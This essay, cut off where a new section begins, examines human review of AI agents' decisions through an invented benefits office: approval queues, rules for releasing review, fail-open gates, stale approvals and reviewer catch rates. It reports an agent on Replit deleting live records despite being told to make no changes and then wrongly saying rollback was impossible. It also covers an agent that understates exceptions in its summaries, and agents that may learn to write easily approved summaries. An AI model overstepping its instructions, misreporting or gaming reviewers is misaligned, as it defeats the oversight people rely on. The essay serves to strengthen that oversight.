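# When human review of AI decisions should stay: approval queues, clean records and permanent exceptions

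## Human review of AI decisions and how it gets loosened

In human review of AI decisions, a person checks what an AI system proposes to do and then approves, changes or rejects it. Review matters most for AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that can operate other software, because an agent can send a letter or move money itself instead of only recommending it. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, most systems in production include points where a human operator can inspect a proposed action and stop or correct it.

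The usual tool for human review is an approval queue, a list of proposed actions that the software holds until a reviewer decides on each one. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes how the program pauses, shows the reviewer the proposed action and its context, and resumes according to the reviewer's answer.

Many organisations start by sending every AI decision to an approval queue and plan to remove some kinds of decision later. Managers often treat new employees similarly, checking their work fully at first and more lightly after some good months. Whether the same approach suits an AI system depends a lot on which decisions it would apply to.

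### An invented benefits office

In an invented example, a benefits office's AI agent makes 80 proposals in an eight-hour day. One reviewer handles the queue and needs five minutes for each.

| Action class | Proposals a day | Reviewer's time | Tolerable failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to a claimant | 50 | 250 min | 5% |
| Address correction | 15 | 75 min | not set |
| Emergency grant of up to £100 | 10 | 50 min | not set |
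| Change of the bank account that receives payments | 4 | 20 min | 1 in 1,000 |
| Stop of a household's benefit | 1 | 5 min | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 80 | 400 min | |

An action class is a kind of action that one rule governs, and this office has five. The tolerable failure rate is the highest share of wrong actions that the organisation will accept in a class. A rate of 5% for letters allows two or three wrong ones a day. The office makes about 1,000 bank changes in a working year, at four a day, and accepts roughly one wrong change a year. It stops one benefit a day, so a rate of 1 in 10,000 allows one wrong stop in about forty years.

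Those gaps look less extreme given what the office can do about a mistake. An action is reversible if the office can put the affected person back where they would have been and is willing to spend what that takes. Otherwise, it is irreversible. The test applies to the person's situation, not the database, where a clerk could undo all five changes in a minute.

A wrong address can normally be reversed, and a second letter can correct most wrong letters. The office may never recover a wrongly paid grant, but the loss is limited to £100. A bank change can be reversed until the next payment goes out, after which a stranger may have the money while the claimant has none. Stopping a benefit is worse because, although the office can restart the payments and pay the arrears, this does not undo an eviction that happened in the meantime.

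The classes are admittedly coarse. For example, a letter that discloses a claimant's new address to a violent former partner is as irreversible as anything in the table.

People who work with agents seem to make similar distinctions without being told to. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, software practitioners cared whether they could undo an agent's action and work out afterwards what had happened, as well as whether the agent had permission.

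### In the loop, on the loop, and afterwards

"Human-in-the-loop" here means that an AI system's decision takes effect only after a person approves it. "Human-on-the-loop" means that the system acts by default while a person watches and can intervene. A well-known scale of automation levels places the two side by side. On one level, the computer acts if the human approves. On the next, it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time.

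Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the small step from requiring a person's approval to giving that person a veto is a change in kind. They call a person whose approval is required a "gate", because the process produces no decision without that person. They call a person with a veto a "switch", because that person can redirect a process that would otherwise run without them.

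The two differ in what happens when the reviewer is at lunch. If the office requires approval for a bank change, the change waits. If the agent makes the change at noon unless somebody objects, it goes through.

This definition does not cover the quality of the review. A mandatory sign-off remains a gate however routine it becomes, so a reviewer who approves all 80 proposals without reading them is still in the loop. Baum and Laux accept this, and add that a reviewer in the right causal position also needs the capacity, information and authority to use it.

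Baum and Laux count checking afterwards as a delayed form of being on the loop, since the person who reads last week's log can still change how the system behaves next week. But the check comes too late for the decision already made, so when deciding what to release from review, it is clearer to treat checking afterwards separately from being on the loop. If a Friday audit finds the wrong telephone number in Tuesday's letters, the office can write again, but if it finds that Tuesday's benefit stop was wrong, the household has already gone without. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agent systems, makes the same point about an agent that asks only after an irreversible act, describing the exchange as "notification rather than control".

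Usage is much looser than these definitions. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) applies "human-in-the-loop" to systems in which the AI makes most routine decisions and people step in for exceptions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) uses it for almost any active human role in a system's operation, including labelling data. A policy that promises "a human in the loop" may therefore promise very little, so it is worth asking the lunch question about it.

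### From full review to none, one class at a time

Most organisations seem to start with human-in-the-loop. Almost all the interviewees in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that it is today's default, and many expected to move towards human-on-the-loop. One of them, speaking about the energy industry, described building confidence in the system and then seeing how to "incrementally release the human". The exception was defence surveillance, where national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions whatever the technology can do.

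Release from prior approval usually depends on a clean record, which is a run of decisions in one action class with no recorded error or rejection. A promotion rule sets how good the record must be before actions in that class may proceed without it.

Taneja and Weber (2026) describe a working version in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*. Their company, Pheo, ships it as a control on agents that run commands on a computer. The tool sorts each command into one of 33 classes and keeps a separate count for each class on each resource, such as a single code repository. Each human approval adds one to the count, and each rejection resets it to zero. When the count reaches ten, by default, the tool stops requiring approval for that class on that resource. Thirteen of the classes are permanent exceptions, which require human approval however long the clean record grows. They include reading credentials,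 deleting a repository and putting software into live use.

At the benefits office, exceptions aside, a flat rule of ten approvals would release letters from review on the first day, bank changes on the third, and benefit stops after two working weeks. The rule would require the same ten approvals for a class of decisions in which the office tolerates one error in twenty as for a class in which it tolerates one in ten thousand. Taneja and Weber argue that their default is too low and that the number should be derived from the tolerable failure rate.

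*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) illustrates why each class needs a separate record with an agent that restarts services and also replaces passwords and keys. Another restart can often repair a bad restart, but a bad key change can lock the operators out of their own recovery tools. Hundreds of clean restarts don't show whether the agent can handle keys. The same applies to the office, where a thousand good letters are no evidence about bank changes.

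Jarmak also asks for more in the record than a count of approvals. If a reviewer corrects the target of every database query before approving it, the approval rate is 100%, but an unattended agent would repeat the error every time. The record should therefore include the reviewer's changes, the rejected and timed-out proposals, and whatever went wrong later. The thresholds people cite for loosening review are often little more than round numbers. The one Jarmak discusses, about 95% of proposals approved without changes, comes from a single practitioner article that reports no measurements to support it.

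Some designs loosen review in stages. *Soei* (2026) proposes five levels for coding agents. The human first applies every change, later reviews only the claims that the system could not verify, then audits samples, and finally only sets policy and reviews the audit. An earlier design, *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026), makes autonomy harder to gain than to lose. A skill moves up only if its correction rate is low and falling and a person authorises the step, but the system moves it down automatically if corrections rise.

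In *Soei*, too, a system can automatically lose its level when its performance drops, for instance after a change of model. A record describes only the system that earned it, so a new model starts without one, as a new employee does.

What looks like one decision can also be divided into separate classes. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) separates approving a transaction from blocking it. In its worked example, evidence from 6,643 audited cases with 85 errors supported automatic approval but not automatic blocking. The procedure approved 2,777 of the period's 3,267 transactions automatically, blocked none, and sent 490 to people. Reviewers also audited 308 cases to keep the evidence current, so people still reviewed almost a quarter of the transactions. A benefits office could split its grant decisions in the same way, letting the agent pay grants but leaving refusals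 to people.

Much of the work on loosening human review consists of proposals and prototypes. *Hedwig* (2026), a coding agent that adapts to its user, relaxed its check-ins for low-risk plans after a 95% approval rate, but that rate came from only 20 decisions by a simulated user. Signals such as security-sensitive files still kept the check-ins in place. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system that runs scientific computing jobs, lets its agents read files and edit the user's own working directories freely, but every job submission needs approval. Its developers want evidence of reliable work without human correction before they drop approval even for resubmitting a job after a repair.

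Individual users have loosened review further without any rule. The AI company Anthropic studied how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, and that the share exceeds 40% by 750 sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports from the same study that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They do not simply stop paying attention, then, but move from gate to switch in the terms above. Part of the shift may have little to do with a track record. Manual approval was the product's default at the time of the study, and according to the study's text, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), some users may just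 have been adjusting the settings to their taste.

### The case for loosening

The plainest reason for loosening review is the staff time it takes. In the benefits office, review takes 400 of the reviewer's 480 minutes, which leaves little time for hard cases or busy days. If the agent's output grows tenfold, the office needs more than eight reviewers. Business Today's *The most underrated AI investment* warns that a team used to 50 decisions a day may soon face 500, and that review can then become mere approval without anyone having decided that it should. At some volumes, hiring more reviewers is no longer a solution. Zach Maybury, technology chief of the betting company DraftKings, told a conference that "we will never have enough humans to insert in all those loops" (Oreskovic, 2026, *How to run a company*).

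Delay harms people as well as budgets. If all 80 proposals are waiting when the office opens, the last one waits six hours and forty minutes, and it may be an emergency grant for a family with no food. Review meant to prevent wrong payments has then delayed an urgent one. This harm is easy to overlook because errors lead to complaints, while delays often show up only as a longer queue.

Luo and Leon-Garcia note that too many requests, or too little time for them, can lower the quality of review. Taneja and Weber go further, arguing that people end up switching off a control that interrupts them at every consequential action, which leaves them worse protected than if they had never installed it. On this view, some loosening keeps people from abandoning review altogether.

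The most awkward case is the reviewer who goes months without correcting anything. A manager may reasonably ask whether the reviewer is worth the salary. The low correction rate may mean that the agent is good, but Weber and Taneja point out that it can equally mean the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. The number of approvals looks the same either way.

Some figures suggest that the second possibility is plausible. Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026), an opinion piece from a software vendor, repeats Anthropic's numbers for Claude Code. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, and human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89%. Anthropic published these numbers while making automatic mode the default, so they supported a decision it had already made. They also describe people approving commands on a screen and may not apply to benefits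 officers. Still, if a reviewer's catch rate (the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer rejects or corrects) is anywhere near that low, removing the reviewer reduces safety less than it seems to.

These are good reasons, but they do not apply equally to every class. Letters and address corrections make up 65 of the office's 80 proposals and take 325 of its 400 minutes. Taneja and Weber found a similar imbalance when they estimated the effect of different policies on 170 interruptions from a test of their tool. Letting ordinary commands run unattended would have removed 145 of them, and the other 25 all belonged to classes that the tool never releases. In the benefits office, the bank changes and the benefit stop together take 25 minutes a day. Even at ten times the volume, they would fill about half of one reviewer's day, so review time is hardly a reason to release them.

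Quick review isn't always useful, however. A reviewer who spends five minutes on a plausible form may not notice that a fraudster filled it in, but a telephone call to the claimant might reveal it. This raises the questions of when a queue is the wrong design, even for decisions that badly need some control, and which decisions should always require human approval, however long and clean the AI's record.

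## How an approval queue works and where it fails

For example, a claimant tells the benefits office that she has changed banks. The agent reads her message and proposes sending her payments to the new account. The software holds the proposal while a reviewer checks the evidence. If the reviewer approves, a separate program changes the account. Any of these steps can fail without the reviewer noticing, because the reviewer's screen looks much the same whether or not the queue controls what happens to the account.

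### From proposal to decision

The proposal has to be exact. "Update this claimant's payment details" would let the agent choose the account number after the reviewer had approved the change, so the proposal should name the claimant, the old account, the new account and the date of the change. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, requires an approval to cover one exact effect, never a goal. The software computes a digest of the proposal, a short code that changes if any detail changes, and stores it with the approval. If the agent later alters one digit of the account number, the new digest won't match the stored one and the approval won't apply.

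The software can hold the proposal only if the agent has no other way to change the account. Telling the agent to wait is not enough. In a July 2025 case from the same slides, an agent on Replit, a coding platform, erased live records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies after its user had repeatedly told it to make no changes. The agent had credentials that worked on the live system, and no person saw the exact command before it ran.

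The benefits office should therefore not give its agent the password for the payment system. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes such a design for insurance claims and similar work. The agent can ask for an action, but only a separate connector has the credentials, and the connector needs fresh permission for each action.

Some changes may still bypass the queue, such as when a clerk edits the record directly or a nightly import from another agency overwrites account numbers. Bhadane and colleagues exclude such routes from what their design guarantees, since no control can stop an action that never reaches it. The office can at least look for these changes by checking the payment system for any that have no matching approval in the queue.

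An approval queue also has to keep holding changes when part of the system fails. Before the executing program changes an account, it checks the queue for an approval. If the queue's server is down and the program treats the lack of a response as permission, every bank change goes through until the server is back. Jarmak calls this a fail-open gate, one that stops enforcing its boundary when something it depends on fails. Programmers may build this behaviour into gates without much thought because carrying on without a missing component is sensible in other software, such as a spell checker.

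A timeout can do the same damage when the reviewer is missing. If the software approves any request that has waited two hours, the office has moved bank changes from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop without deciding to. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, recommends denying the action by default when supervisors are unreachable or the approval system fails. That works for a bank change, since the old account normally stays open for a while, but much less well for an emergency grant, because a denial leaves the family without food. An overdue grant request should go to a second reviewer instead of lapsing.

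A reviewer who opens the proposal needs evidence she can take in within five minutes. IMDA advises short requests that make the risk clear instead of long logs, but the agent often writes the short version itself. In an invented insurance case from Bhadane and colleagues, a document contains three separate exceptions to the underwriting guidelines. The agent summarises them as "one material issue" and recommends the policy, and a junior underwriter approves it from the summary. Company rules require someone more senior to approve a policy on a property of that value, but the software lets him do it anyway.

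At the benefits office, the summary might read "claimant has changed banks, form complete". This could be true but omit that the request came from an email address somebody added to her record the day before. Bhadane and colleagues store recorded facts separately from the agent's description of them, so that the description cannot replace the facts. The reviewer should see the new email address next to the summary, taken directly from the office's records.

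### When an approval goes stale

The facts may shift after the reviewer approves the change but before the program makes it. In another example from Bhadane and colleagues, an agent may approve insurance payouts below $5,000 without senior review, and it approves one of $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a new estimate puts the loss at $7,200. The approval was correct when the agent gave it, but the company can no longer rely on it.

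One remedy is to separate an approval, which is a recorded decision, from an allowance, which is current permission to act on that decision. The software records every fact the decision was based on. If any of those facts changes, the allowance ends permanently, even if the fact later returns to its old value. The connector checks the allowance immediately before it acts, and nothing may change between the check and the action.

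An approval can go stale even if nobody withdraws it. In a live test reported in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026), one agent session read a protected file and queued a change to it for approval. A second session then obtained approval for a newer change and saved it. When the system released the first session's approval, the executing program checked who was asking, which file and operation the approval covered, and whether the permission had changed. It did not check whether the file had changed, so it overwrote the newer version with the older one.

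Carrying out approved changes in the wrong order could easily send a claimant's money to the wrong bank account. For example, a claimant asks for account A on Monday, notices that she gave the wrong number, and asks for account B on Tuesday. The reviewer approves both, but a technical fault delays the first change until after the second. Her money then goes to account A, although the reviewer did nothing unreasonable. To prevent this, the office can word the approval as "change from the present account to A" and have the program stop if the present account is no longer the one the reviewer saw.

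An expiry time offers only limited protection, because the account can change before the approval expires. UT Austin's example allows 15 minutes. Some products instead let approval last for a working session. According to IMDA, Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy needs new approval for file edits in each session, and can require it again for a command the user had already approved if a later version looks suspicious.

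The approval should also work only once. If the program pays an emergency grant and the confirmation gets lost, it may try again and pay £200 instead of £100. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) treats an approval as a right to one execution, which the program must claim before it acts, so it can't use the same approval to retry. The office still doesn't know whether the first attempt worked, so *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) distinguishes between actions the program may execute, actions it has executed and actions whose result somebody has observed. The office should check the payment system before anyone tries again, and not rely on the agent's account, which may be wrong. In the Replit case, the agent reported that a rollback was impossible, but a restore worked.

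Bhadane and colleagues tested their design on 42 scripted cases, which included 23 actions that the rules, applied to the final facts, should have stopped. A version that did not recheck actions after approval let 15 of them take effect. The version with rechecking let through one, whose facts changed after the program had sent it. The comparison favors the design because the researchers wrote both the cases and the rules and compared it with a version that could not recheck. Two of them also give email addresses at RunCtrl, which suggests a commercial interest. The researchers acknowledge that an ordinary policy check at execution could have detected many of the same changes.

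Rechecking also gives reviewers more work. In the same test, it raised the number of proposed actions sent to a person from 5 to 14 out of 43. One of the extra holds was unnecessary, because the amount had changed but stayed within the same limit. Even so, finance regulators are interested in checks just before execution. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) reports that the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed a framework in July that covers these checks, though the framework does not count as regulatory guidance.

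### Can the reviewer prevent a wrong payment?

The software may do all of this correctly and still leave the reviewer unable to prevent a wrong payment. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a person can do this effectively if and only if four conditions hold:

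- Causal power: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what to do about the risk.
- Self-control: the person can decide on any available course of action and follow through.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to do what the role is for.

Reviewers do not gain causal power from what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work. The test for a change of bank details is to create a dummy claimant, reject a change to her account number, and check whether the number in the payment system has stayed the same.

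Jarmak's own approval queue failed an audit of this kind. She had built it for decisions she did not permit her agent to make, so the agent could prepare an action but had to wait for a person to approve it. The audit found scripts that failed open when a component was missing. It also found that the software could build and run commands without the validation the gate required, which made it less certain that what ran was what the reviewer had seen. The system could report an approval even when the action had bypassed the reviewer.

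Another of Jarmak's systems required a reproducible failure before anyone could change the code, and that check also stopped working when one program was missing from the machine. These are two cases from one developer, and she does not claim to know how common such faults are. They are worrying because she had designed the queue to keep those decisions with people, and its design looked cautious until she tested it.

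She now recommends testing a gate by trying to break it in a contained environment. The tester removes each component in turn, rejects some proposals and lets others time out, presents an old approval, and tries other routes to the same action, checking after each attempt what actually changed. The benefits office could do this in an afternoon with the dummy claimant and would learn more than it would by reading its own policy.

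Epistemic access requires only that the reviewer know enough to recognise a suspicious bank change and know what she can do about it. The form and the agent's summary are not enough for that, but it may be enough to show her that the email address was changed recently and give her a telephone number that was on file before the change.

These two conditions may affect each other. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less connected to the crash, and they also felt less knowledgeable about the situation. A reviewer whose rejections change nothing might stop trying to understand the cases, although the experiment measured how people felt and not how well they reviewed.

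Self-control can fail because a reviewer is exhausted or because the job is so dull that her mind wanders (the next section covers lapses of attention). It can also fail because of how the office runs the queue. A reviewer with 60 proposals waiting and a target of 12 an hour can reject a bank change in principle, but she cannot spend 20 minutes finding out whether she should. The remedy is to give her more time, however the problem is classified. Sterz and colleagues count time pressure mainly against epistemic access and causal power, while Jarmak counts it against self-control and asks whether the person can decide without "a forced default or impossible queue constraint".

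The fourth condition is easiest to overlook in a benefits office, where the reviewer presumably means well. But if her manager judges her by the length of the queue, she has a reason to approve. Sterz and colleagues also point out that people may leave a wrong output alone if overriding it means writing a report. An office that requires reasons only for rejections therefore gives its reviewers an incentive to approve, because approving takes less time. IMDA's suggestion for high-risk actions avoids this by requiring a written justification before the person approves or rejects.

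Managers can influence all this by how they design the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on workshops about such jobs and links the four conditions to stimulating work that leaves people some autonomy. It acknowledges that good job design may not stop somebody with conflicting interests.

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for reducing the risk. A reviewer who lacks one of them is therefore not responsible for the wrong payment, even if her name is on the approval. Jarmak concludes that naming such a reviewer makes the decision look legitimate without making it safer, and shifts the blame to the person with the least control.

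The four conditions come from a conceptual argument, and as Jarmak notes, nobody has validated them as a universal test. Each can also be met to a greater or lesser degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough in a given context. It seems reasonable to demand more for stopping a household's benefit than for sending a letter. But the conditions replace the vague question of whether oversight is "meaningful" with several that the office can answer.

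### How long a proposal waits

The office's reviewer can complete 12 reviews an hour, and the agent makes 10 proposals an hour. Nothing would have to wait if a proposal arrived exactly every six minutes and each review took exactly five. But some proposals do wait, because they bunch together, some reviews take longer than others, and the reviewer cannot save idle minutes for the next rush.

For the simplest random queue, the average time from proposal to decision is:

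average time in hours = 1 / (reviews per hour − arrivals per hour)

With ten arrivals an hour, a proposal spends an average of 1 / (12 − 10) hours, or 30 minutes, in the system, 25 minutes waiting and five under review. Multiplying this average time by the arrival rate gives the average number of proposals in the system, including the one under review.

| Arrivals an hour | Proposals in an eight-hour day | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time to a decision | Average number in the system |
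|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 83% | 30 min | 5 |
| 11 | 88 | 92% | 1 hour | 11 |
| 11.8 | 94.4 | 98% | 5 hours | 59 |

An 18% increase in proposals makes the average time ten times as long. At 12 or more an hour, there is no stable average and the backlog keeps growing. Filling 72 of the reviewer's 80 idle minutes a day with more proposals would lead to the conditions in the bottom row of the table, which is awkward for managers because the idle time looks like waste.

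The formula assumes that proposals arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times vary randomly around five minutes, with many short ones and a few long ones, and that one reviewer takes proposals in order of arrival. It gives a long-run average in working hours, with each day's backlog carried over to the next. If the queue started empty and 11.8 proposals arrived an hour, the average wait would take weeks to get close to five hours. But real proposals often come in waves, for example on a Monday morning, which makes waits longer than the formula predicts.

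*Queue & AI* (2026), which models people checking AI drafts as a queue with a single server, adds that waiting time depends on how much review times vary as well as on their average. If every review took exactly five minutes, the average wait before review would fall from 25 minutes to 12.5. If the reviewer then took the sensible precaution of telephoning the claimant about each of the four bank changes, and those reviews took 20 minutes while the rest still took five, her daily work would rise from 400 minutes to 460. The average wait would rise from 12.5 minutes to 87.5 for all 80 proposals, including the letters.

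This matters most for the emergency grants. Under the table's assumptions, about 14% of proposals take more than twice the average time, so at the office's present volume, one or two of the ten grants each day would take over an hour. At 11.8 arrivals an hour, with the office open from nine to five, a family that applied at one in the afternoon would on average get a decision at ten the next morning. About one grant in five would take longer than a full working day.

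The reviewer could avoid most of this delay without more staff by always taking waiting grants first. Grants would then take about 11 minutes on average, even at 11.8 arrivals an hour. The other proposals would take over half an hour longer than before, which matters little for a letter.

Delay can also make decisions worse. The longer a proposal waits, the older the agent's evidence is when the reviewer reads it, and the more likely the facts are to have changed before the program acts. Rechecking catches some of these changes, but the proposal then goes back for another review. If one proposal in ten came back once, the reviewer would face 11 arrivals an hour instead of ten, and each pass through the queue would take an hour. The office therefore needs spare capacity for these repeat reviews as well as for new proposals.

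*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a design for governing AI output where errors have severe consequences, caps what enters review so that the workload never exceeds the reviewers' capacity. For this office, the cap would be 96 five-minute reviews a day. This keeps the reviewer from having to rush but doesn't help people whose cases are outside the cap. *Flow-by-Flow* sends those cases through a separate route, which also needs enough capacity, or a second queue will form there.

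### What review costs

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* reports that human oversight accounts for 70% to 75% of the variable cost of an agent doing a customer-service task in banking. Tokens, the units of text that AI providers charge for, often account for 20% to 25%. On these figures, halving the cost of oversight would reduce variable costs by more than a third, compared with about an eighth at most from halving the price of tokens.

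These are a consultancy's own estimates, and they exclude fixed costs such as infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent. They also vary with the task, since an agent that writes code uses far more tokens. In another banking example, onboarding new customers, McKinsey expects experts to review only 10% to 20% of the agent's runs. The benefits office reviews everything, so oversight could well be an even larger share of its costs.

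Even when review is the most expensive part of running an agent, the whole process can still be much cheaper than the one it replaced, so review's large share of the cost is not necessarily a reason to cut it. McKinsey estimates that agents can lower the total cost of onboarding a bank customer from about $50–150 to about $10–30, with two to four teams of people still providing oversight.

*Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times column by a technology executive at the database company MongoDB, uses the same McKinsey figures to argue that banks should know which risk each human checkpoint is meant to reduce and whether it does. The column adds that even if people rarely intervene at a checkpoint, the bank may still need it for audit or accountability.

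## What reviewers catch and what they miss

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes a problem that arises when engineers automate most of an industrial process and keep a person to supervise it. The person has to take over when the machine fails, but she no longer does the routine work that kept her skills up. As the machine takes on more of the work, she gets less practice and the cases that reach her become more unusual. A benefits officer who used to decide every grant may be in the same position after two years of approving an agent's proposals.

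Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi conclude in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, reasons and actions faster than a reviewer can read them, so the reviewer relies on shortcuts, such as trusting fluent text or assuming that code works because it passed its tests. Approving one request after another wears down the reviewer's attention. Because the agent does the work, the reviewer also gets less practice at the judgement needed to spot its mistakes.

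They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on how often people approve its proposals, approvals from tired reviewers count as successes, and the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve. This need not happen in an office whose supplier never collects approval data.

This position paper draws much of its evidence from people's own accounts and from studies of other uses of AI, such as essay writing. One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks her to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. That is a good reason to expect adapting to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to do it. Experiments on programmers and doctors give a better idea of how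 large these effects are.

### The reviewer as a detector

A reviewer works like a smoke alarm, in that she is useful only if she reacts to the right things. Her catch rate determines how many of the agent's mistakes get past her:

share of actions that are wrong after review = agent's error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose the benefits office's agent proposes 50 letters a day and gets four of them, or 8%, wrong. A reviewer who catches half of the wrong letters lets two through, which lowers the error rate to 4%, within the office's limit of 5%. A reviewer who catches 14% of them lowers the rate only to 6.9%, which is still over the limit.

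The same formula gives the catch rate an action class needs. If the agent gets one bank change in 200 wrong, it makes about five wrong proposals a year. The office tolerates one wrong change a year, so the reviewer must catch four of the five, or 80%.

The office also needs to know how many correct proposals the reviewer rejects, because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a catch rate of 100% but no family would get an emergency grant.

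### Mistakes that look fine

Reviewers do much better when something visibly goes wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, and in two others it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment pointing out the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect, which the checks didn't detect. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

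Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. They recognised four more but failed to repair them. A reviewer in an approval queue could have rejected the code without repairing it, so the equivalent catch rate is 32 out of 71, or 45%.

Most of the people who missed a defect had checked something. Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of those they did only something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent added up a customer's charges but failed to subtract refunds. Rerunning the example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 cases,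 but misread it in five of them.

Something similar could easily happen with a change of bank details. Checking that the form is complete is too generic to catch fraud, since a fraudster also fills in every field. The reviewer has to think of what could be wrong and look for evidence of it.

The office also can't rely on her to know when she has missed something. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants left a silent defect in place, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were a somewhat better guide. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they caught.

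Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. Some of the difference may be time spent repairing the defect, so these figures don't show that doubling the time would fix the problem. The successful participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing, possibly because they were reading or thinking, so a manager who judged reviewers by their clicks might favour the wrong ones.

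Skill in the underlying work seemed to matter more than familiarity with AI. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Still, the pattern is some reason to give the queue to somebody who knows benefits well, even if she is new to the software.

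The overall figure of 39% also depends on which defects the researchers planted. Participants resolved 75% of the defects in the refund task but only 8% in another, a wider gap than the researchers expected. The tasks were short, and at least one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to check carefully. Dissanayake and colleagues show how people can miss errors while actively checking, but they do not provide a general catch rate that could be applied to a benefits office.

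### Fatigue, volume and rare errors

A much larger test produced a much lower catch rate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused it.

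Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with fatigue, but it could also reflect that testers who clicked through prompts without reading reached the fiftieth sooner. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no project of their own to lose, so they probably had less reason to be careful than a developer at work or a benefits officer.

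The benefits office's reviewer reaches her fiftieth proposal about five hours into the day. She spends minutes on each one, not seconds, so there is no reason to expect her catch rate to fall to 5%. But a change to bank details can usually wait overnight, so the office could easily have her review those first thing in the morning.

Anthropic also compared the testers with the automatic check it was promoting, which blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. Of the 116 that the check allowed, the testers caught six, or 5%. That is well below their overall rate, so the commands the check missed seem to have been harder for people too. An organisation that puts a human behind an automatic check shouldn't assume that the two will miss different things. The test covered only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the check would block a safe one.

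Rarity alone may make errors harder to catch. If the agent gets one bank change in 200 wrong, the reviewer will see a wrong one about every ten weeks, and the correct ones in between will lead her to think the agent is reliable. One of the 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described the effect: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

The experiment gives this some support. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. If one success can undo the warning from a visible failure, ten weeks of successes should do so easily. But the group with a correct task in between had only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

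The interviewees also said that they checked less when they were in a hurry. The usual queue formula assumes that review time doesn't depend on how many proposals are waiting, but a reviewer may speed up when she sees a backlog, which shortens the queue and lowers her catch rate. If the volume rises and the queue stays short, the manager should find out why.

Some people stop reviewing because of the volume. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

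### Seeing the machine's answer first

An approval queue shows the reviewer the agent's answer before she has formed her own. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point to two biases this can produce. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one saw, whatever its source.

The machine's answer may also influence where people look. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes a study that tracked viewers' eye movements over colonoscopy video. When software marked suspicious spots, their eyes travelled a shorter distance. That is efficient if the software marks everything that matters, but a problem if the viewer is supposed to find what it missed. A benefits reviewer might likewise read the two fields the agent highlighted and skip the email address that somebody changed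 yesterday.

More explanation from the agent may not help reviewers catch more mistakes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi note that people rarely study explanations in detail, and that an explanation can itself be wrong or become another anchor for the reviewer's judgment. One of their suggestions is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's.

### Whether working with AI erodes skill

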